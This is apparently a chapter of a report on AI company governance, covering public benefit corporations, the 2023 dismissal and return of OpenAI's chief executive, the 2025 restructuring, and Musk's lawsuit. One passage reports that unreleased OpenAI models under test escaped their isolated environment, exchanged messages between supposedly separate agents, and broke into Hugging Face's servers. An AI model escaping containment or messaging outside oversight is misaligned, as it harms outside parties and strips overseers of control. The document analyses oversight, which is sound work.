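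Studies of venture capital show that investors do not avoid PBCs. Dorff and colleagues collected data on all 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary profit-seeking funds, although their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of comparable companies. PBCs that sold to consumers received more on average than those that did not. One possible explanation is that investors valued the label mainly as marketing, but Dorff and colleagues also considered others. They concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary factor in investors' decisions.

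Chen and Mezzanotti had a much larger sample and a comparison group. Of the Delaware PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when they adjusted for founding year and excluded companies that had converted from one form to the other. They attribute much of the gap to investors with social aims, because investment in PBCs fell in states that barred public pension funds from considering such aims. Venture-backed PBCs also did at least as well as similar companies when their investors came to sell.

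This is good news for investors, but it is little evidence of how PBCs affect outsiders. If PBCs often gave up large profits to protect other people, their investors would probably do somewhat worse, unless the mission attracted enough customers and staff to make up for it. The closest thing to direct evidence is Dammann's comparison of environmental and social ratings, in which listed PBCs were essentially indistinguishable from ordinary corporations. Many scholars distrust those ratings, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that the PBC form by itself makes companies less harmful.

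### Permission to give up profit, and a form used in reverse

Defenders of the form can reply that it was meant to permit a company to sacrifice profit, not to force it to. Suppose the board in the example had done the safety work, launched three months late and lost $1 billion in sales. Under the Craigslist ruling, the board of an ordinary corporation would have to justify the delay by the company's long-run value. The board of a PBC could write in its minutes that it gave up the money to protect people who will never be customers, and section 365 would protect that decision as firmly as it protected the decision to release without the safety work.

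Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told HeadTopics that the public benefit corporation lets companies with a sincere mission pursue it "without fear of being sued". He compared the form to a friend who waits for you at the gym at five in the morning, which makes you more likely to turn up but doesn't force you to. On this view, the balancing duty works mainly by changing what directors discuss. That might have mattered at DuPont's 1984 meeting, where nobody had the job of representing the town.

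Legal experts disagree about how much the permission adds. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, found that the form differs little from an ordinary corporation apart from its stated purpose. Some lawyers think ordinary boards already have all the freedom they need.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt makes a more specific criticism, aimed at OpenAI. Delaware wrote the statute for companies that start out seeking profit and want to add a public purpose. But a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, which became a PBC in October 2025 to make room for profit. Goldblatt argues that, as a result, three parts of the statute don't work as intended.

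Public benefit corporation law protects directors of a profit-first company who sacrifice profit for the mission, but in a company that starts from its mission, the same protection covers directors who sacrifice the mission for profit. Exculpation also excuses the decisions that a mission-controlled body most needs to police. Finally, when a mission is as broad as OpenAI's and the profit motive is now legitimate, the balancing test gives a court no standard for judging the directors' choices.

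Not For Private Gain raised the first problem in 2025, while the restructuring was still a proposal. It warned that directors of the new company would no longer have a primary duty to advance the charitable mission. The agreement with the attorneys general answers part of that objection because it excludes profit from decisions about safety and security. Goldblatt's argument still applies to other decisions, such as what to charge and whom to serve. The protection also depends on who decides whether a particular launch is a question of safety.

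Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021 and did not give up a nonprofit's duty to become one. The reversal that Goldblatt describes therefore does not apply to it, but the lack of a benchmark does. Experts quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit in its IPO filing* (2026) say the company's filings leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Jill Fisch, who with a co-author questioned the form's value, told HeadTopics that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "really contestable" at present. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to benefit humanity in the long term than that it has broken a promise to plant a million trees, particularly when its directors can argue that a safer company at the frontier is better than a reckless one.

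Goldblatt does not think that a stricter statute would solve the problem, because commercial pressure can build for years without ever requiring a board vote. He expects a company's structure to make failures visible and costly rather than to prevent them. The footwear company Allbirds, one of the best-known listed PBCs, changed course openly. In 2026, after a long fall in its share price, it left the shoe business for AI computing infrastructure and dropped its PBC status. It told investors in a regulatory filing that it would no longer balance their interests against environmental conservation.

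## How investors, employees and suppliers pull a board towards profit

Allbirds gave up its environmental commitment after its share price had fallen for years. A company can come under similar pressure while it is doing well, even if most of its shareholders would rather it behaved better. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) explains how this happens and calls it amoral drift.

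### The takeover bid

Hart and Zingales assume that people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for it. Someone may pay full price for shares in a polluting company and still vote for it to clean up. Each shareholder has a weight λ between 0 and 1, which plays the same role in their decisions as λ did in the company's decisions in the model above.

A hypothetical company has thousands of small shareholders, and its shares are worth $100 each as long as it runs its factory cleanly. A dirtier process would raise their value to $111 but do $20 of harm to outsiders for every share, leaving society $9 a share worse off. A bidder who cares only about money offers $110 for each share and promises to pay it whether or not he gets a majority. He says that if he gets one, he will switch to the dirty process and force everyone who refused his offer to sell at $105 a share.

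One shareholder has a λ of 0.6 and dislikes the plan. This is what she would receive per share:

| | She sells | She refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bid succeeds | $110 | $105 |
| The bid fails | $110, and she can buy back in at $100 | A share worth $100 |

Selling pays better in both cases. If her sale alone decided the outcome, she would count the harm at 0.6 × $20, or $12 a share, and refuse to sell. But with thousands of other holders, her sale almost certainly won't decide it. If the chance that it does is one in 10,000, the $12 shrinks to about a tenth of a cent, so she sells. Everyone else, including people with a λ of 1, reasons the same way, and the bid succeeds.

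If the shareholders had voted on the bid, the result could have been different. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome, because it makes a difference only in that case. Our shareholder would then weigh a gain of $10 against harm she values at $12, and vote no. So would anyone else with a λ above 0.5. If such people held most of the shares, the company would stay clean.

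Even without a takeover bid, a board that fears one may adopt the dirty process itself, because raising the share price leaves a bidder less to gain.

Takeovers do not make dirty companies clean either. A billionaire who wanted to clean one up would have to pay at least $111 for each share, which would be worth $100 afterwards. He would lose at least $11 a share, and everyone who shared his concern would prefer somebody else to take the loss. Hart and Zingales conclude that an unrestricted takeover market pushes public companies towards indifference to social harm and never away from it.

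Hart and Zingales also point out that such a market no longer exists in the United States. Delaware court rulings have made it hard to force out holdouts at a price well below the original offer. Many boards can also use a poison pill, a defence that makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive, so in practice a bidder has to win a shareholder vote first. They therefore thought that the drift might be weaker than before, and that it survived mainly because directors and fund managers wrongly believed they had a duty to maximise the share price. Five years later, in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales observed that some shareholders were pressing companies to take actions that might lower the companies' market value.

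Hart and Zingales (2017) describe several ways a founder can try to keep a company clean. She can keep shares with extra votes, write a mission into the charter and hope that courts enforce it, or appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales thought such a board worked well for charities but badly for businesses, because a board that nobody can remove also protects incompetent managers. They were interested, though, in a combination in which a charitable foundation holds a large block of a company's shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does at the Danish brewer. By then OpenAI had already put a nonprofit in charge, and that nonprofit later came to control a business with outside investors.

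### Staff and suppliers who hold shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that a company can drift towards profit even if it is safe from a hostile takeover, because its employees and suppliers put pressure on it. Nobody could have made a hostile bid for OpenAI in 2023, for example, because it was not listed and its controlling nonprofit had no shares to buy.

The engineers who can build frontier models and the data centres needed to train them are scarce, so both can be expensive. Young companies rarely have enough cash to pay for them, and banks are reluctant to lend to businesses with such uncertain prospects, so the companies offer shares in future profits instead. An employee or supplier who accepts these shares becomes a superstakeholder.

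Owning shares changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of doubling a company's value and a 40% chance of bankrupting it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the launch succeeds and loses her job if it fails. A colleague with $2 million of shares would have $2.4 million on average after the launch, so he has a reason to favour it. He also has little to fear from bankruptcy if rival companies are eager to hire him. Ownership affects a cloud provider in a similar way. If it sells computing power for cash, it wants a customer that will stay in business and pay its bills, but if it also owns part of the customer, it gains when a risky launch succeeds.

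Superstakeholders can also do more damage than ordinary shareholders. A company can carry on under a different owner when an unhappy shareholder sells, but its work stops if most of its engineers leave or its cloud provider cuts it off. According to the Harvard chapter, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be practically paralysed without Microsoft's servers.

Venture capital funds usually add to the pressure, because they expect most of their investments to fail and depend on one or two huge successes. At OpenAI, they had no seats on the nonprofit's board. Several invested by buying shares from employees, which gave them influence over the staff that they did not have over the directors.

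### How OpenAI was set up from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. Elon Musk gave $38 million, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. In Delaware, normally only the directors or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

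Donations did not cover the cost of computing power. In 2019, OpenAI set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors, moved its employees into one of them and gave them equity too. The nonprofit's board remained in charge of the whole group. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the terms that were meant to protect the mission:

- The agreement governing one subsidiary put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".
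- Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.
- Investors would get no commercial rights to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Much of the money is thought to have been credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. If the highest cap on investor returns applied to the full $13 billion, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion before reaching it. The cap could determine who received profits beyond that point. Until then, each extra dollar of profit was worth as much to Microsoft as it would have been without a cap, so the cap did little to reduce anyone's incentive to pursue profit.

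Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the partnership had a commercial purpose from the start.

In late 2023, a majority of OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, and they had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft and the employees outside the board had no vote on such a decision, but they stood to gain from the company's growth and could stop it from operating.

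### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three did not work there: AI policy expert Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their public statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

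The directors gave few details at the time. More came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft reached a federal court in Oakland. Musk, who by then owned a competitor, claimed that the defendants had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on May 18. Musk's claims did not require the jury to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

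Toner testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than one event, according to Fortune (2026). She said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was used to the board not being told much (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors had not been confident they knew enough to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

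Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, gave the testimony that bore most directly on safety. According to Dupré, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

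The dismissal was related to the mission, because a board cannot weigh the risks to outsiders if it cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it. But the directors were not trying to stop a particular launch or pay for a particular precaution. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models (quoted in Read, *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*).

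### Five days in November

Altman's dismissal put a great deal of OpenAI employees' money at risk. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm. Outside investors began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, and Thrive suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to the Harvard chapter.

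Microsoft learned of the decision moments before it took effect. By the next morning, it had set up a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and would take over their equity in OpenAI. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion, Gulf News reported from the trial. At 3 a.m. on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

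A few hours later, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, count 700 signatories among the company's 770 employees, or 91%. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95% had signed by Monday afternoon. The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Murati, who had been interim chief executive before Shear, also signed.

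The directors gave way, and Altman returned to his job five days after they fired him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The first new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman had discussed both appointments with Nadella beforehand. Most later appointees also came from senior positions in government and technology.

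The directors kept the same legal powers throughout the five days. No court overruled them, and no investor voted against them. They could have kept Altman out, but they might have been left running a nonprofit with hardly any staff.

### Money, loyalty and the board's silence

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that employees used their power to protect the value of their shares. The pending sale makes this plausible, since few people would accept losing a payment of several million dollars without objecting. But almost as many employees could have signed the letter for other reasons.

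Many employees may have been loyal to Altman, or unwilling to accept the removal of a successful leader on the basis of one vague sentence. The directors made little effort to explain themselves. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella testified that he asked several times what had happened and never got a meaningful answer. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's reconstruction of the events, in which the directors also failed to win over executives and employees.

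Another motive for signing was fear that the company would collapse. Murati distrusted Altman and had given Sutskever material for his complaint, yet she wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever also came to fear that the dismissal would destroy the company, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026). Neither can have signed out of trust in Altman's honesty. But OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, so wanting to protect their own shares would have led them to the same decision as wanting to save the company.

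The testimony of Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is harder to explain by money. She told the jury that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Her position was something like that of the shareholder who sells to the dirty bidder. She did not like the outcome, but given what she expected everyone else to do, refusing would not have prevented something worse.

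The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what employees wanted. Signing was also a much smaller step than resigning, because employees would not have to leave if the threat worked. Colleagues called some of those who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign, and once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused stood apart from nearly all their coworkers.

Microsoft's offer makes it harder still to tell whether employees were moved by money or loyalty. Because Microsoft was prepared to take over their equity, they could follow Altman without giving up their fortunes, so someone who cared only about Altman and someone who cared only about money would both have signed. If Altman had left for a start-up that could not afford to replace their shares, the loyal employee would still have threatened to follow him, while the other would have had reason to hesitate. That did not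 happen, so we cannot tell from the episode how many employees were in each group.

Some people at OpenAI did care about the nonprofit's mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court for permission to support Musk's case and accused OpenAI of abandoning the mission that had attracted them (Goldman, 2025). But all twelve had already left, so their views are weak evidence about the hundreds who signed the letter and stayed.

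The directors might have won if they had handled the dismissal better. They had more evidence than they showed. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever had sent the outside directors dozens of pages of messages and documents, and that some directors saw such memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role. Two of the company's most senior executives had provided much of the material. Fewer people might have signed if the board had secured those executives' public support in advance, agreed on a permanent successor and explained its reasons to the staff and Microsoft on the first day.

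Better preparation would have had drawbacks. Publishing the evidence would have exposed the people who had complained, and the directors had taken legal advice before saying so little. Better preparation would not have saved the share sale either, because investors about to pay such a high price would have had reason to hesitate if Altman left under almost any circumstances. An orderly dismissal would probably have weakened the revolt, but no trial testimony shows that it would have prevented the revolt.

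The Harvard chapter suggests one possible reason the board was poorly prepared. The directors had no shareholders to answer to, and most took no part in daily business, so they may not have realised how employees and Microsoft would react. If so, their independence from investors also left them badly informed about the people the company depended on. But Sutskever, who worked with those people every day, also misjudged their reaction.

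Microsoft's reasons are easier to identify than the employees'. According to Republic World, Nadella denied pressing the board to reinstate Altman but acknowledged helping him return. He said he wanted to protect Microsoft's customers from disruption, was "very worried" about a mass departure, and did not want Altman and Brockman to start a competitor. These are ordinary business concerns for a company with $13 billion invested and products built on OpenAI's technology. A Microsoft executive testified that the partnership had brought in almost $9.5 billion in revenue by March 2025. Whatever Nadella intended, the directors could not ignore Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

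The evidence that superstakeholders have power is much stronger than the evidence that greed motivated them. Employees who cared mainly about safety could use the same power to stop a board from taking reckless risks, if enough of them agreed and had somewhere else to go. Some have left OpenAI over concerns about safety, including the group that founded Anthropic in 2021, but they were a small part of the staff and OpenAI carried on without them. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. An employer or investor is more likely to make such an offer to people whose work will earn money than to people who want to slow that work down.

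## The OpenAI Foundation's powers since the 2025 restructuring

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company but could not get rid of its chief executive. A year later, OpenAI planned to end that control by restructuring so that the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, had authority over the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, for which Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

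OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, subject to conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed with OpenAI, sets out similar terms in more detail.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, when the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

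The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and with it the nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap. All shareholders now own ordinary stock and keep their share of the company's value however large it becomes. In return, the Foundation got a stake worth about $130 billion at closing, which gains value whenever the company does. The Foundation therefore does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, and probably worse if OpenAI becomes so profitable that the cap would have applied. Not For Private Gain criticizes the change because the cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

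The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive shares later, that partly offsets this. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional stock, and the amount grows with the price.

The nonprofit also gained free use of the company's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to technical protection against AI risks.

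In the old subsidiary, the nonprofit's charitable purpose took priority over profit. OpenAI Group's directors may now balance the two, except on safety and security.

The Foundation's new wealth gives it a reason to want growth. If OpenAI Group gave up a launch that would have added $10 billion to its value, the Foundation, with its 26% stake, would miss out on $2.6 billion. Its directors might regret that for entirely charitable reasons, because the money would have paid for medical research.

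Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's board would have more alternatives in a dispute with Microsoft than it did in 2023, although a contract of that size still ties the companies together.

### Choosing directors and approving deals

The OpenAI Foundation has five main controls over the company, including those that the attorneys general help to enforce. They differ most in what happens when nobody uses them.

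| Control | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing and removing OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's board | The sitting directors stay |
| Approving major transactions and charter changes | The Foundation's board, in writing | The company may not go ahead |
| Delaying or halting the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Unclear, because the contract is unpublished |
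| Considering only the mission on safety and security | Each director of OpenAI Group | The decision stands unless someone challenges it |
| Notice to the attorneys general | The Foundation, and then the attorney general | In California, the Foundation may give its consent after 21 days |

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's directors comes from Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Its board can replace the directors at any time without proving misconduct. In practice, the board needs to know that something has gone wrong, but the California agreement does not require it to review the directors' performance. The agreement describes the power to appoint directors as the Foundation's alone but does not use the word "sole" for the power to remove them. Even if other stockholders could also remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

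The Foundation's prior written approval is required for six kinds of action:

- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing the statement of its mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

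This is the strongest of the controls because the company has to ask. The Foundation's board learns of the plan in advance, and the plan cannot go ahead if a divided or distracted board fails to answer. But the list covers who owns and controls OpenAI and little of what the company does. It leaves out launching a model, buying computing power and signing a military contract.

No investor has a termination right under the California agreement. However, the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, and the Foundation would then lose control of the company.

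OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public makes the future of Class N more important. The company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It has since postponed the listing until 2027. Because the draft is confidential, the public does not yet have disclosures about who would control the listed company like those in Anthropic's prospectus. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. If the listing required new shares that carried a vote for directors, the Foundation would normally have to approve them first.

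### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and its chair is not allowed to sit on OpenAI Group's board. The computer scientist Zico Kolter has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. It oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models, and it can require extra precautions or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

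Under an approval right, a committee that does nothing blocks a launch if the company must wait for its consent, but not if the company may proceed until the committee objects. OpenAI has not published the contract, although it had to give the attorney general a copy.

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 suggests that OpenAI delays models when the committee asks. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data before a "final review" had held a model back on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that a mission guardian at OpenAI has changed what the company did. It also weakens the criticism by Weissman, an opponent of the deal, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control is "illusory" because the nonprofit had never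 imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. Some may have happened before the restructuring, because the committee has had its present powers since September 2024.

The committee depends on the company for information. Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same safety information as those directors, but he has no similar right to information that managers don't send to the board.

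The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why that matters. Unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it did not, staff may have failed to report the signs because they did not recognise them as warnings.

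The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack either, because the models were still in testing. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but it would have had to examine test environments long before it received a finished model for review.

The directors are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though it has hired people to make grants. When asked at the trial about safety research staff, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was explaining where the researchers work, and a committee can supervise research without doing it, but it would still need someone to read the test results. The company must supply the staff and resources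 that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement over how much, so the committee could probably get help if the board insisted.

### Deciding by the mission alone

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Read literally, this goes further than weighing outsiders' losses equally with the company's own. In the invented example, a company with a λ of 1 would pay up to $10 billion for safety work that prevented $10 billion of expected harm. Directors who could not consider stockholders' financial interests would have no direct reason to refuse to pay $15 billion for the same work.

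In practice, directors would ask what else $15 billion could do for the mission. They could also count the benefits of an early release, such as faster medical research, so the rule does not require them to choose the safest option. A director might argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for research and increases the Foundation's grants. Taylor made that connection when he announced the restructuring, writing that the nonprofit's stake grows with the company's success and pays for its philanthropy. The California agreement does not address this argument, and if a court accepted it, directors would again be able to consider profit, as a means of serving the mission.

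The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is also difficult to enforce on safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the two bodies' boards accountable for safety because neither body's mission explicitly mentions it. Jennings's office interprets the mission as including safe development and distribution, which would help in a Delaware case, but that interpretation does not bind a judge.

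The rule's scope is uncertain too. It covers everything the committee's members decide in that role and OpenAI Group's own decisions on safety and security. In its first assessment of the deal, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. A company that blocked a safety law could increase the danger to outsiders even if its directors never treated the lobbying as a safety issue.

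The rule applies automatically, but enforcing it requires someone to notice a breach and go to court. Most stockholders are unlikely to sue because they would gain from the profits that the rule requires directors to ignore. The Foundation is the obvious exception, but most of its board members would be among the defendants.

### Nine directors on both boards

By October 2026, the Foundation had 11 directors, and all but Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance and to advance the mission and commercial success together.

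Suppose OpenAI Group's board rejects $2 billion of safety work and approves a launch, as in the invented example. The Foundation's board could then replace the directors responsible. But nine of its members would be judging their own decision, on the same evidence they had when they made it. If the board decides by simple majority, the other two would need four of the nine to change their minds.

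A director who serves on both boards can reach different conclusions in each role because the duties differ. He might vote for a high price on OpenAI Group's board, which may balance profit against the mission, and oppose it on the Foundation's board, where he owes his duty to the mission and the public. The California agreement requires such directors to attend annual training on this difference, provided by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may help a director who is confused about his duties, but it cannot give him an independent view of his own decision.

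Complete separation of the two boards also has a drawback. Directors who sit on both hear about problems earlier, and the outside directors of 2023 were poorly informed. The attorneys general settled for a compromise in which the committee chair attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote there, and a second Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year.

OpenAI met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Christiano in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, calls this the bare minimum. Christiano is hardly a token choice, though. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track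 to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also joined the safety committee, where he and Kolter are the only members without seats on the company's board. They can therefore question managers about a plan they have not already approved.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their companies are OpenAI customers. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides whether a business relationship could compromise a director's judgement. Directors who run customer companies have a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI, and removing its managers would certainly cause one. They do not necessarily want OpenAI to take risks, however, since an unsafe product could hurt their banks.

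### What the attorneys general can do

In California, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of the state

The notice must include all the material facts to count. The attorney general may hire experts to study it and charge the Foundation for their work. He also gets advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

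The attorney general's right to notice is weaker than a veto because the California agreement does not say that the Foundation must wait for his approval. If he objects, he has to persuade the Foundation or go to the state court in San Francisco, which handles all disputes under the agreement. The agreement contains no schedule of fines, and neither side can end it alone.

The duty to notify the attorney general does not cover the release of a dangerous model. The attorney general would have to learn about the release another way, and might do so at the meetings the agreement provides for. These take place quarterly with senior company staff and twice a year with members of the Foundation's board. OpenAI Group must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published its first report when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, but the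 deadline was still several weeks away.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's mission. He claimed that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached that trust by building a business for investors, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI replied that his gifts had come with no promise to remain a nonprofit, and that Musk had once sought control of a for-profit version.

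*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Musk asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the restructuring. These remedies would have gone far beyond what the attorneys general had obtained.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk said he had grasped the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known enough to sue by 2021.

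The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, and one of them noted the value it had created for the nonprofit, CBS News reported. Musk announced that he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI later appealed there in a separate dispute with OpenAI over trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

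Time limits on lawsuits make it especially hard for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually. If they sue at the first sign of commercial ambition, they have little harm to show, but if they wait until the change is obvious, the deadline may have passed. Musk was also an unusual donor because he had a competing company and could afford a long trial. Few others could take his place, because most people who fund OpenAI now buy shares and so cannot claim to have made a gift.

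That leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office takes OpenAI's to be "all of humanity". Most of those people cannot vote for her, and her office has many other responsibilities.

Bonta has shown he is willing to go to court. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California could bring such claims against a developer with no nonprofit parent, and the 2025 agreement did not change either side's rights in other litigation. To win a case about the mission-only rule, the state would need evidence of what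 OpenAI's directors considered when they made decisions about testing.

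## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder shares

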